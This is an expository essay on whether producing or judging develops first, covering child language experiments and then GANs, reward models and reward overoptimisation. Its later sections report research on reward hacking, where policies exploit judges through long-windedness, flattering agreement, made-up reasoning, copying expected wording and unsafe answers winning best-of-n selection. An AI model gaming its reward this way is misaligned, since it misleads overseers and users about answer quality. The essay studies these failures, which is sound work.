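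In 1975 Chapman and Miller tested 15 English-speaking children aged 20 to 32 months. In the speaking task, a child watched an event, such as a boy doll hitting a girl doll, and described it. In the listening task, the child heard a sentence, such as "The boy is hitting the girl", and acted it out with the dolls. Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers report in *Asymmetries in Language Use Reveal Asymmetries in the Grammar* that when both characters were people or animals, the children put the words in the right order 83.7% of the time but acted the sentence out correctly only 66.5% of the time.

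A child who ignored word order would score about 50% on either task, so guessing can't explain the gap between speaking and listening. The children's speaking scores were two-thirds of the way from that baseline to a perfect score, and their listening scores were one-third of the way.

Acting out a sentence is hard for a two-year-old, however. Cannizzaro and Hendriks used an easier listening task in *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, which tested 32 Dutch children aged from about two and a half to four. Each child heard a sentence such as "The car is pushing the cow" and pointed to one of two moving pictures, one of the car pushing the cow and the other of the cow pushing the car. To test speaking, the experimenters asked the child to tell a hand puppet with its eyes closed what was happening in a single picture.

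In both experiments, children understood a sentence best when a living thing acted on an object, and had trouble when an object acted on a living thing:

| Kind of sentence | English, 20–32 months | Dutch, two-year-olds | Dutch, three-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is pushing the bus | 94% | 72% | 79% |
| The cow is pushing the dog | 67% | 40% | 73% |
| The bus is pushing the car | 65% | 54% | 71% |
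| The car is pushing the cow | 50% | 48% | 54% |

The Dutch children did much better at speaking than at understanding. Cannizzaro and Hendriks compared the two tasks using only the items that a child had answered clearly in both. Two-year-olds understood 62% of these and said 81% in the right order. Three-year-olds understood 71% and said 93% in the right order. Most of the evidence comes from the three-year-olds, because only five of the 15 two-year-olds said enough to be included.

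The children also did a task in which they only had to look at the pictures, and it revealed no hidden understanding. Adults directed nearly 80% of their looks to the right picture within a second of hearing the subject of the sentence, while children never got above 60% in three seconds. But the adults had to choose a picture, which gave them a reason to look for the right one, and the three-year-olds may have found simply watching dull. The three-year-olds also made plenty of mistakes in the pointing task, though, where they had more to do than watch.

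Speaking may require less knowledge than it seems. When children described a picture in the right order, they usually looked first at the one pushing, then at the one being pushed shortly after they had started speaking. A child who named things in the order of looking at them would get the word order right without knowing any rule. The children had also just heard similar sentences in the looking task, so they had a pattern to fill in. Cannizzaro and Hendriks take the children's looks as a sign that they plan sentences much as adults do, which may also be true. But a listener can't use the same shortcut, and has to know that the thing named first is the one pushing, and rely on this even when the sentence describes a car pushing a cow.

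Infants know something about word order well before any of this. At 17 months, those who hear "Where is Cookie Monster washing Big Bird?" look more at the matching video than at one where Big Bird does the washing. Few children of that age can say such a sentence, so by the lenient standard of looking experiments, understanding comes first here too. Children learn only later to rely on word order when it conflicts with another cue, such as the unlikelihood of a car pushing a cow.

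### "Him" and "himself"

Pronouns are the best-known case of speaking before understanding. According to *The Development of Temporal Concepts*, children say "him" and "her" from the age of two or three, but usually don't understand them as adults do until six. They don't have this trouble with "himself". If an elephant and a crocodile are standing together and English-speaking children under about six hear "The elephant is hitting him", they accept a picture of the elephant hitting itself roughly half the time.

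Hendriks, Siekman and colleagues (2007), in *Pronouns in competition*, explain this with Optimality Theory, which treats a grammar as a ranked list of rules that speakers and listeners are allowed to break. The best candidate is the one that does least damage to the higher rules. For simple sentences, three rules are enough. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. "Himself" must refer to the subject of its own clause.
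2. Avoid pronouns, such as "him".
3. Avoid reflexives, such as "himself".

A speaker starts with a meaning and compares possible wordings, while a listener starts with the wording and compares possible meanings.

| Starting point | Candidate | Rule broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker means that Bert washed Bert | "Bert washed himself" | 3 | Wins |
| | "Bert washed him" | 2 | Loses |
| Speaker means that Bert washed Ernie | "Bert washed himself" | 1 and 3 | Loses |
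| | "Bert washed him" | 2 | Wins |
| Listener hears "Bert washed himself" | Bert washed Bert | 3 | Wins |
| | Bert washed Ernie | 1 and 3 | Loses |
| Listener hears "Bert washed him" | Bert washed Bert | 2 | Tie |
| | Bert washed Ernie | 2 | Tie |

The rules always give the speaker one best word, but they don't give a listener who hears "him" one best meaning, because the pronoun breaks the second rule whatever it means. A child who uses only these rules will therefore speak correctly but have to guess what "him" means when listening.

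Adults choose between the two meanings by considering what the speaker could have said instead. If the speaker had meant that Bert washed Bert, "himself" would have been the better choice. The speaker said "him", so Bert washed somebody else. On this account, children already have the right grammar but lack the habit of checking a meaning from the speaker's side.

Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers explain the trouble with word order in a similar way. One rule is that the subject comes before the object, and another is that the subject should be more animate than the object. They suggest that young children rank the second rule too high. This doesn't affect their speech, because a child who wants to say that the car is pushing the cow already knows which one is pushing, and changing the word order wouldn't make the car more animate. But when children hear the same sentence, the second rule leads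 them to think the cow is pushing the car.

But that explanation doesn't fit all the results. When both characters are animals, the animacy rule can't favour either, so the children should follow word order every time. In Chapman and Miller's experiment they followed it only two-thirds of the time. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that children may also be influenced by what stands out in the scene, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to test. The Dutch children were also better at putting words in the right order when the subject was a living thing, which the theory didn't predict.

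The account of pronouns makes the clearer prediction that children who are good at taking other people's perspectives should be better at understanding "him". *Children's Pronoun Interpretation Problems Are Related to Theory of Mind and Inhibition* (Kuijper, Hartman and Hendriks, 2021) tested this with 121 Dutch children aged 6 to 12, many of whom had autism or ADHD. The children heard a sentence and pressed a key to show whether it matched a picture. When the sentence was "The elephant is hitting him" and the elephant was hitting itself, the three groups correctly answered "no" 75% to 87% of the time. With "himself" they were right at least 97% of the time, so a general habit of answering "yes" didn't cause the errors with "him".

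To test perspective-taking, the experimenters told stories in which one character is wrong about what another believes. In one story, Maria learns that a bake sale has only waffles, and the child must work out what Maria thinks Sam believes is on sale. Children who did better on such questions made fewer mistakes with "him". So did children who were better at stopping themselves from pressing a button, which fits the idea that listeners have to suppress the wrong meaning. Working memory, the cause of these mistakes according to a rival theory, had no detectable effect.

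These results support the perspective-taking account only weakly. When Kuijper and colleagues took age into account, perspective-taking and self-control were no longer statistically significant predictors. Older children may simply be better at all the tasks. The children with autism or ADHD did worse on the stories but not reliably worse with "him", which is a problem for a theory that links the two. Kuijper and colleagues suggest that imagining what any speaker would have said becomes an automatic part of grammar, unlike working out what a particular person believes. If so, the stories measured a somewhat different skill from the one the theory depends on.

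The speaking test was also less informative than its near-perfect scores suggest. The children almost never said "him" when they should have said "himself", but they hardly said "him" at all. When one animal did something to the other, they were free to name the second animal, as in "The elephant is hitting the crocodile", and they did so 95% of the time. Dutch adults also mostly name the animal in such situations.

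### Easier tests and other languages

Some of the gap between understanding and speaking comes from the tests. In *Preschoolers' comprehension of pronouns and reflexives*, researchers gave Dutch three- and four-year-olds an ordinary task that required a response, and also tracked their eye movements. The children's responses showed no understanding of pronouns at either age, but their eye movements showed understanding emerging at four, about when children use the same words appropriately in speech. The researchers concluded that the gap is smaller than others had assumed.

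Tracking children's eyes made most of the gap disappear for "him" but not for word order. This counts against blaming task demands for every case of speaking before understanding. Task demands may not fully explain the gap for "him" either, because a child who looks a little more at the right picture may still be unsure enough to accept the wrong one.

Comparing languages raises a harder problem for Hendriks's account. *Symmetry in comprehension and production of pronouns* (2010) reports a picture task that tested understanding in 44 German-speaking and 54 Hebrew-speaking children, and a speaking task with 44 German speakers and 60 Hebrew speakers. German-speaking children understood pronouns correctly from about four years and three months, and didn't misuse them in speech. Hebrew-speaking children both misunderstood and misused pronouns until about six, saying the equivalent of "The girl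 drew her" when the girl was drawing herself.

Fifty of the Hebrew-speaking children did both tasks, and those who misused pronouns were the ones who misunderstood them. This is stronger evidence than similar averages on the two tasks, which could occur even if different children made the mistakes on each. If these children had been using a grammar like the one in the table, they should have spoken correctly. Their mistakes seem more likely to come from not yet knowing what the pronoun means.

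So neither pattern holds for children in general. Dutch children seem to have trouble only as listeners, Hebrew-speaking children as both speakers and listeners, and German-speaking children hardly at all after age four. Kuijper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has satisfactorily explained why the pattern differs between languages.

### How the speaker knows

In Turkish, a past-tense verb's ending has to show how the speaker knows what happened. *Çocuk geldi* means that the boy came and the speaker saw it. *Çocuk gelmiş* means that the boy came and the speaker worked it out or heard it from someone. Linguists call such endings evidentials. In a national survey, mothers reported that 98% of three-year-olds used *-di* and 93% used *-miş*.

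Ünal and Papafragou tested whether children use these endings correctly. Three- to six-year-olds watched a puppet show. Sometimes the curtains stayed open while the puppet did something, such as stacking blocks. At other times the curtains closed at the crucial moment, so the children saw the puppet with a limp balloon and later with an inflated one. The children then described what had happened.

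For the listening test, a new group of children watched two films of the same event, one with the curtains open throughout and one with them closed in the middle. An experimenter described the event with one of the endings and asked, "Which one did I describe?" Averaging the results for the two endings gives these figures:

| Age | Used the right ending | Chose the right film |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 50% |
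| 4 | 86% | 52% |
| 5–6 | 86% | 61% |
| Adults | 95% | 91% |

The speaking figures leave out descriptions in other tenses, which were fairly common among the three-year-olds. Guessing would give 50% in both columns. The three-year-olds used the endings correctly nine times out of ten but showed no sign of understanding them, which is the widest gap of all the cases here. Each test had only 10 to 12 children of each age, but the gap is far too large for the small samples to explain.

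Comparing two films did not seem to confuse the children, who nearly always chose correctly when the experimenter named an object, such as a giraffe. Ünal and Papafragou also tried a simpler test with four- to six-year-olds. One puppet watched an event that the child could also see, while another looked behind a curtain at something the child couldn't see. The child heard a description of the visible event and had to say which puppet had spoken. If the ending was wrong for the visible event, the puppet looking behind the curtain was the better answer. The children chose the puppet at the visible event 65% of the time when the ending was right and 64% when it was wrong, so they seem to have ignored the ending.

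Ünal and Papafragou think that listening is harder because listeners have to consider how someone else found something out, while speakers only need to know how they found it out themselves. To test this, they removed the endings from the task. They asked some children which puppet they should ask to find out more about, say, stacking, and others which film had stacking in it. Children were right 61% of the time about the puppets and 73% about the films.

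This supports the explanation, but the two questions differ in more than perspective. "If you want to find out more about stacking, which puppet should you ask?" is also longer and stranger than "Which one has stacking?", which may explain some of the difference in results.

Turkish children may also understand the endings better when they can use them to decide whom to trust, which is a more ordinary task than matching a sentence to a film. *Children's understanding of source reliability and knowledge generalizability from grammatical cues* cites research in which children noticed whether a speaker had experienced something directly or only heard about it, and trusted direct experience more.

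Ünal and Papafragou acknowledge that children must have understood something about the endings to learn them from other people. They suggest that children start with a rough link between each ending and a kind of experience. This link could be enough for children to choose an ending for their own experience, but not to work out someone else's. The argument that understanding must come first would then be correct about this rough knowledge, even though children reach the adult standard sooner in speaking than in understanding.

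### Saying that a sentence is wrong

All these listening tests measure whether the listener understands what a sentence means. Judging whether the sentence is grammatical is a separate ability. An adult who hears a child say "Daddy goed to work" understands it and also knows that it is ungrammatical. An adult can also tell that "The blicket were sleeping" is ungrammatical without knowing what a blicket is. To judge a sentence this way, a person has to pay attention to its form, compare it with what the speaker should have said, and ignore whether it is true or sensible.

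In the early 1970s, Jill and Peter de Villiers asked young children to tell a puppet whether commands such as "Brush your teeth" and "Teeth your brush" were right or wrong. In a 1974 paper, they compared children's judgements of word order with their speech and understanding, and found that the ability to judge developed last. Children who used the right order themselves often accepted the wrong one from the puppet. Some objected only when a command was absurd, such as an order to throw the sky, so they were judging the request rather than the grammar.

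Later research has found the same delay with subtler distinctions. English speakers can say "John looks like he is sick" if they have seen John, but if they have only seen a row of medicine bottles by his bed, they would say "It looks like John is sick". Ünal and Papafragou describe a study of recorded conversations in which children began to choose appropriately between such forms at two or three. In another study, children aged four to six had to say whether such sentences were good or silly descriptions of a picture. Adults rejected the first form when the evidence was indirect, but the children accepted everything. The two studies tested different children, so the exact delay is uncertain, but it appears to be at least a year.

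Children who accept an odd sentence may still notice that it is odd and think it good enough. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds played a hiding game in which a toy cow had to be in the pink box. Most of them didn't object when someone said that the cow *may* be in the pink box. But when they could choose between "may be" and "has to be", they overwhelmingly chose the stronger statement, so they could rank the two sentences at an age when most of them didn't yet reject the weaker one.

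The same help didn't work for the Turkish endings. Ünal and Papafragou had two puppets watch an event with the child and describe it in the same words but with different endings. The child then chose which puppet "said it better". Adults chose correctly about nine times out of ten, but children aged three to six did no better than chance. The children again did very well when one puppet called a giraffe a duck, so they understood the game.

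This result is also hard to reconcile with Ünal and Papafragou's own explanation. The puppets had seen exactly what the child had seen, so the child didn't need to imagine a different point of view. The child could have thought "How would I say it?" and chosen the puppet that said the same. Children of this age usually pick the right ending when they speak, so they should have been able to do this. Apparently they couldn't use that skill to judge somebody else's sentence, or didn't think to try.

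Children seem to judge language much earlier if the judgment doesn't have to be deliberate. Ünal and Papafragou cite an experiment that measured how infants turned their heads towards recorded speech and found that they were already sensitive to the *-s* of "she runs" at 19 months. English-speaking children add this ending to unfamiliar verbs by the age of two or three, but they can't reliably use it to work out whether a sentence they hear is about one person or several until after five.

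## Networks trained as judges of other networks

A child who judges sentences also speaks them, which makes it hard to study one ability without the other. In machines, engineers often give the two jobs to separate networks. One network produces images or answers, the other judges them, and the first is trained on those judgments. Researchers can then stop training one network and observe how the other develops. But engineers also choose when each network is trained, so the order in which the two abilities appear may only reflect that choice.

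### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, say of a face. The discriminator takes a picture and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the picture came from a collection of real photographs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

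Each round of training has two steps:

1. The generator makes a batch of pictures. The training program adjusts the discriminator so that D rises for a batch of real photographs and falls for the generated pictures.
2. The generator makes another batch. The program adjusts the generator so that D rises for these pictures.

A single quantity covers both aims:

V = average of log D(real photograph) + average of log(1 − D(generated picture))

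The discriminator's updates raise V, and the generator's updates lower it.

For any given generator, there is a best possible discriminator. Let p_data(x) be how often a picture x occurs among the real photographs, and p_gen(x) how often the generator makes it. The picture contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. This is highest where its slope, p_data(x)/D(x) − p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)), is zero, which gives

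D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

If a picture is four times as common among the generated pictures as among the real ones, the judge's best estimate of the probability that it is real, D, is 1/5. As the generator improves, the two frequencies approach each other and the best D approaches 1/2. With ideal training, the generator would eventually match the frequencies of the real pictures exactly, and the judge could only guess.

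### When the discriminator gets ahead

Suppose the real examples are all numbers close to 10, and the generator so far outputs only 0. A half-trained discriminator might follow the gentle curve D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.2(x − 5))), and a well-trained one the steep curve D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−4(x − 5))). Outputting 1 instead of 0 would be a slight improvement. The table shows how each discriminator responds to that change.

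| Discriminator | D(0) | D(1) | Change in log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained | 27% | 31% | −0.058 |
| Well-trained | 0.0000002% | 0.00001% | −0.0000001 |

The generator learns from the change in the last column, which is about half a million times smaller with the better discriminator. A pupil whose essays always get zero has the same problem, because a slightly better essay gets zero too.

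Goodfellow and colleagues knew that this happens early in training, when the generator's pictures are easy to reject. They suggested training the generator to raise log D instead of lowering log(1 − D). In the example, log D rises by 4 with the well-trained discriminator, so the generator gets a strong training signal. But *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) reports that even with this change, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves, and training becomes very unstable.

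Arjovsky and Bottou also measured how quickly a discriminator can outperform a generator. They trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator soon told real pictures from generated ones perfectly, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. This happened even when the generator had trained for 25 passes and its pictures looked very good. According to *From GAN to WGAN* (2019), the learning signal to the generator shrank by a factor of up to 100,000 within 4,000 discriminator updates.

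The explanation is geometric. A generator that starts from a hundred random numbers can reach only a very thin slice of all possible pictures with thousands of pixels. Real photographs probably occupy a thin slice too. Two such slices hardly ever coincide, just as two curves drawn at random on a page may cross at a few points but almost never run along each other. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator then exists, however close the slices are. The discriminator can therefore succeed by using differences that no human viewer would notice.

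These results are weak evidence that judging comes first. The discriminator in the freezing experiment got ahead because it was the only network learning. The generator can also get ahead. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that if it trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator, it may turn many different random inputs into the same picture. In normal training, developers decide how many updates each network gets and try to keep the two roughly level. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one update of each.

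The figure of 50 updates suggests that telling two fixed sets of pictures apart, which is a narrow kind of judging, is much easier than making good pictures.

### A judge of one generator

The discriminator's best score for a picture is D = p_real / (p_real + p_gen), where p_real and p_gen are the picture's probabilities under the real collection and the generator, so the best score can change when the generator does. For pictures found in neither the real collection nor the current generator's output, the formula gives 0/0 and training does not constrain D. A discriminator could therefore reject every picture its generator makes and still accept a child's scribble as real.

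The discriminator may also gradually stop recognising fakes that it used to reject. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) explains that this happens because training normally uses only the generator's latest pictures. The generator can then go back to making the earlier ones. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that this forgetting can keep training from converging.

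Chen, Zhai and Houlsby (2018), in *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting*, demonstrated this forgetting in an ordinary classifier. It learned ten tasks in succession, each to pick out one kind of object from the other nine. The task changed every 1,000 updates, and each time the classifier's accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. It fell substantially even when the classifier returned to the first task. Chen and colleagues then gave a GAN's discriminator a second task, recognising how far a picture had been rotated, which encouraged it to keep what it had learned about pictures in general. On a large collection of photographs, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures improved from 56.7 to 47.6. Much of the forgetting therefore seems to come from the narrowness of the discriminator's task, and a broader task reduces it.

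*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced a GAN called BigGAN, provides the clearest evidence against a general advantage for judges. BigGAN's discriminators correctly classified more than 98% of the photographs they had trained on, but only 50% to 55% of photographs they hadn't seen, which is no better than guessing. They had memorised the training photographs. The generator apparently hadn't, since its pictures looked clearly different from the most similar training photographs, so in this case the producer generalised better than the judge. BigGAN's developers didn't consider this a problem, because a discriminator can give the generator a useful signal without being able to judge new photographs.

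### Training a reward model

A reward model learns from people's preferences between answers, so its verdicts have more to do with quality than a discriminator's do. The formula given earlier turns the scores of two answers into P, the probability that people prefer one to the other. Training reduces a loss, a number that is larger the worse the model predicted the actual preference:

loss = −log P(preferred over rejected)

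The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred answer trails by two points. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it. Training therefore teaches the model which of two answers people prefer, but not whether either is good enough.

Developers usually build a judge from a language model that can already write, because a judge must understand an answer before scoring it, and there are far too few preference pairs to teach a network a language. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that even with pretraining, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance until they had trained on about 2,000 comparisons.

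A writer can also judge to some extent before any training as a judge. Dong and colleagues simply asked a chat model from Meta, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which of two answers was better. They then trained the same model as a reward model. These are its scores on RewardBench, a test made up of such pairs:

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, simply asked | 93.6% | 44.3% | 71.3% | 73.5% |
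| Same model, trained as a reward model | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% |

In this procedure, the ability to produce develops first. The network learns to write and picks up some ability to judge during pretraining, but it becomes a good judge only after further training.

### What the small scoring layer shows

Millidge instead took the way developers build reward models as evidence that judging is easy compared with acting, since the part they add is often tiny and has never received much training effort.

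The added layer in Llama 3 has only 4,096 weights, about one for every two million in the whole network. But the layer it replaces, which produces text, works the same way. It uses 4,096 weights to score each possible next token, just as the new layer scores a whole answer. By Millidge's reasoning, choosing the next token would be easy too. In both cases, the billions of weights in the earlier layers do nearly all the computation.

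Those weights usually change during training too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, adjusted every weight in their reward models along with the new layer. A judge can also work without an added layer. Dong and colleagues trained a second judge that read both answers and wrote "A" or "B", using the model's ordinary writing layer. It did about as well as the reward model on chat and safety, and much better on reasoning, where it scored 94.7%.

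Small judges that are separate networks are better evidence for Millidge's view. Dong and colleagues cite a judge with only 0.4 billion weights that guided the training of a much larger policy. Swamy and colleagues also found, in summarisation experiments, that a small judge was about as good as a large one. However, Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to better results on a wide range of instructions, from 3 million weights up to 3 billion. Swamy and colleagues note that developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy.

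Researchers are also putting more effort into training reward models. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes pretraining them on a large scale. The reward model learns to recognise whether answers come from the same policy or different ones, which requires no human preference data.

A weaker version of Millidge's inference still holds. A network needs comparatively little extra training to become a useful judge, but only after it has learned to write.

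### Do reward models generalise better than policies?

Dong and colleagues conjectured that reward models usually generalise better than policies, but they didn't test this. They measured how accurate their reward models were, how much the models favoured long answers, and how well the resulting policy did on standard tests. On one chat test, the policy scored 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.5% after direct training on preference pairs. It scored 31.3% after three rounds in which the reward model ranked the policy's own answers and the policy learned from the best and worst of them.

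This improvement would be expected if the reward model generalised better, but it has other possible explanations. The policy was learning from its own fresh answers, which may help in itself. The reward model may also have been useful simply because it started from a better network. It began as Meta's chat model, which scored 22.9% on the same chat test, whereas the policy began as Dong and colleagues' own fine-tuned model, which scored 10.2%. They had used Meta's model for the reward model because their own wasn't ready yet.

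Later work has made fairer comparisons, with results that depend on the conditions. In the experiments described earlier, Swamy and colleagues found that a separate judge had no extra advantage on new material. Razin and colleagues found that it did have an advantage when the wording was new, but often not when the subject was new.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) varied what each network was able to learn. When the researchers froze the first half of the policy's layers, training through a reward model worked better than direct training. When they instead gave the reward model too little capacity, direct training worked better. They also reduced the number of preference pairs from 9,000 to 1,000, and learning a separate reward model worked better when pairs were scarce. This last result supports the idea that scoring takes fewer examples to learn than producing,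 but it doesn't show that scoring also works better on unfamiliar material.

Whether a network is better at judging or producing can depend on its training data. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises experiments by Tang and colleagues that compared policies trained on a fixed set of answers with policies trained on fresh answers they generated themselves. The first group was better at picking the preferred answer of a pair but wrote worse answers. Making the models larger didn't remove the difference.

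None of these studies tests exactly what Dong and colleagues conjectured. Swamy and Razin compared one way of scoring answers with another, and the other studies compared finished policies. A direct test would give a judge and a writer with the same origin the same unfamiliar material and measure how much worse each performed. Even then, the answer could depend on whether one measured the drop in percentage points or as the share of successes lost, as in the earlier example with one rival and 999 rivals.

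### Optimising against a reward model

A reward model in use also has to stay accurate while a policy learns to score highly on it. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, applies here.

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement in 2022. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and called its verdicts the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by this model, then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by a simpler method, *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks the one with the highest score.

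With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's own score kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy's choice of answers has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

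reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The table gives an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, in which the reward model's own score rises with d.

| Answers to choose from | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
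| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data led to higher gold scores. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights exploited the judge about equally. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from where the policies started, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was nearly the same.

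Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate judge network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits policies trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues extended this work in September 2026 by asking how much a given amount of preference data can achieve. Their gold judge had 70 billion weights, and their reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the reward models on anything from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then let them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the best achievable improvement grew roughly as

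√(the smaller of K and log M)

This growth is extremely slow. According to the formula, repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The pattern held for reward models of all sizes, and also when a third of the labels were changed at random to imitate human inconsistency. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about as well, so the 1.2 billion figure is not very reliable.

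The formula is based on the fact that the best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by an amount that grows as √(log n). Choosing from more answers helps only while the judge has enough information to tell the best ones apart, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. Aouad and colleagues assume in their proof that the quality of one answer gives no information about that of any other. Real reward models do generalize from one answer to others, or they would be useless on new prompts. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the formula than for this explanation of it.

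### Accurate on ordinary answers, wrong on selected ones

A judge can be right about almost every answer it normally sees and still pick bad ones when it has many to choose from. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a confident but invented reference, and that the reward model always gives such answers its highest score. Otherwise it makes no mistakes. In a test on random pairs of answers it would be right 99.8% of the time, because few pairs contain the trick. But the answer it picks from a larger set would often be a bad one:

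| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer contains the trick |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The reward model is the same throughout. Selection makes its rare mistake common.

Ordinary random errors wouldn't have this effect. Gao and colleagues considered a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Measured from the average, the expected quality of an answer is then

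quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores four points above average is really about two points better. A higher score still means a better answer, so the gold score should never fall. It did fall in the experiments, so the reward models must also have made another kind of error.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point with a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount. This judge still picks the best answer every time, even though all its scores are wrong. The harmful errors are those that favour the outputs optimisation selects. In one case the paper describes, a change to a prompt raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the model copy the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at its actual task,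 finding defects.

Using a second judge as a filter doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems in which one network rejects unsafe answers and another picks the best of the rest. The filter will occasionally accept an unsafe answer. If such answers tend to score highly with the second network, choosing from more candidates makes an unsafe answer more likely to be picked.

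A bias that looks negligible in a reward model's scores for ordinary answers can still have a large effect on a network trained with those scores. In Dong and colleagues' reward model, the average correlation between an answer's length and its score was only 0.06. Yet the network they trained with it wrote much longer answers than before, and they suspected this bias was the cause. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists long-windedness, flattering agreement and made-up reasoning among the common results of overoptimisation.

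Reinforcement learning can move a policy's answers very far from those it gave before training. Dong and colleagues cite a training run at Anthropic in which the policy's answers became, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as probable as they had been at the start. Preference pairs collected at the start would contain hardly any answers like these.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small experiment on legal questions in which a model was rewarded for surface features of its answers and not penalized for failing to reach a conclusion. During training the surface score rose, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell. The share of replies in the required format dropped by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. When the model did answer, it was right slightly more often than before, though it gave too few answers for this to mean much. It may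 have kept its knowledge of law but learned to reply without reaching a conclusion. Because a fixed rule scored the answers, the result illustrates the danger of a bad target better than the weaknesses of a trained judge.

Accuracy on new comparisons is still a somewhat useful measure of a reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on new comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more training data. But testing on these comparisons can't reveal an error that hardly ever occurs until a policy learns to produce it.

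One remedy is to keep training the judge. Dong and colleagues describe how the developers of Claude and Llama 2 repeatedly collected new preferences on answers from their latest policies. These comparisons include whatever the policy has recently learned to exploit, so the reward model can learn to score it lower. A GAN's discriminator is corrected in a similar way at every round. The experiments on forgetting suggest that developers should also keep the old comparisons. The correction also requires people who can recognise the bad answers. Dong and colleagues couldn't afford to collect new human preferences, so they trained their own policy against a fixed reward model.

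## Judging against producing in finished AI models

Tests of a fully trained model can show whether it judges better than it produces, but not which ability developed first. For example, a model that is better at checking sums than doing them may have learned either skill first. Researchers can also test how robust each ability is by making the material harder, or having a stronger model write it, and seeing which ability gets worse.

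### Writing a story and answering questions about it

In 2023 GPT-4 wrote a fluent story about three friends who built a house and spent years "sketching designs". When asked about the story, it answered that the friends had sketched only one design. West, Lu and colleagues suggested in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that such models learn to produce expert-looking work without understanding it, whereas people nearly always understand a kind of work before they can produce it well.

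"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. In one version, the model wrote its own answer, and crowd workers decided whether it was correct. In the other, it had to pick the correct answer from a list. People did both versions too. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them, and on 7 sets both models did.

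The paradox compares models with people. West and colleagues claim that a person who wrote as well as GPT-4 would judge better than GPT-4, which could be true even if GPT-4 judged better than it wrote. With pictures, models were better at choosing than at producing, though people were better still at choosing. But different networks made and judged the pictures, and West and colleagues assumed, without testing, that most people would make worse pictures than the model.

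Producing should also be easier here, as with balanced brackets, because a writer can stick to a safe way of continuing a conversation, while someone choosing from a list has to reject the other options, however misleading they are.

West and colleagues' best evidence about robustness comes from varying the incorrect answer choices. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the other summaries were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both cases.

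Models also made frequent mistakes when answering questions about text they had written, and people who read the same text made fewer. West and colleagues did not test people on their own writing because they assumed people would answer almost perfectly.

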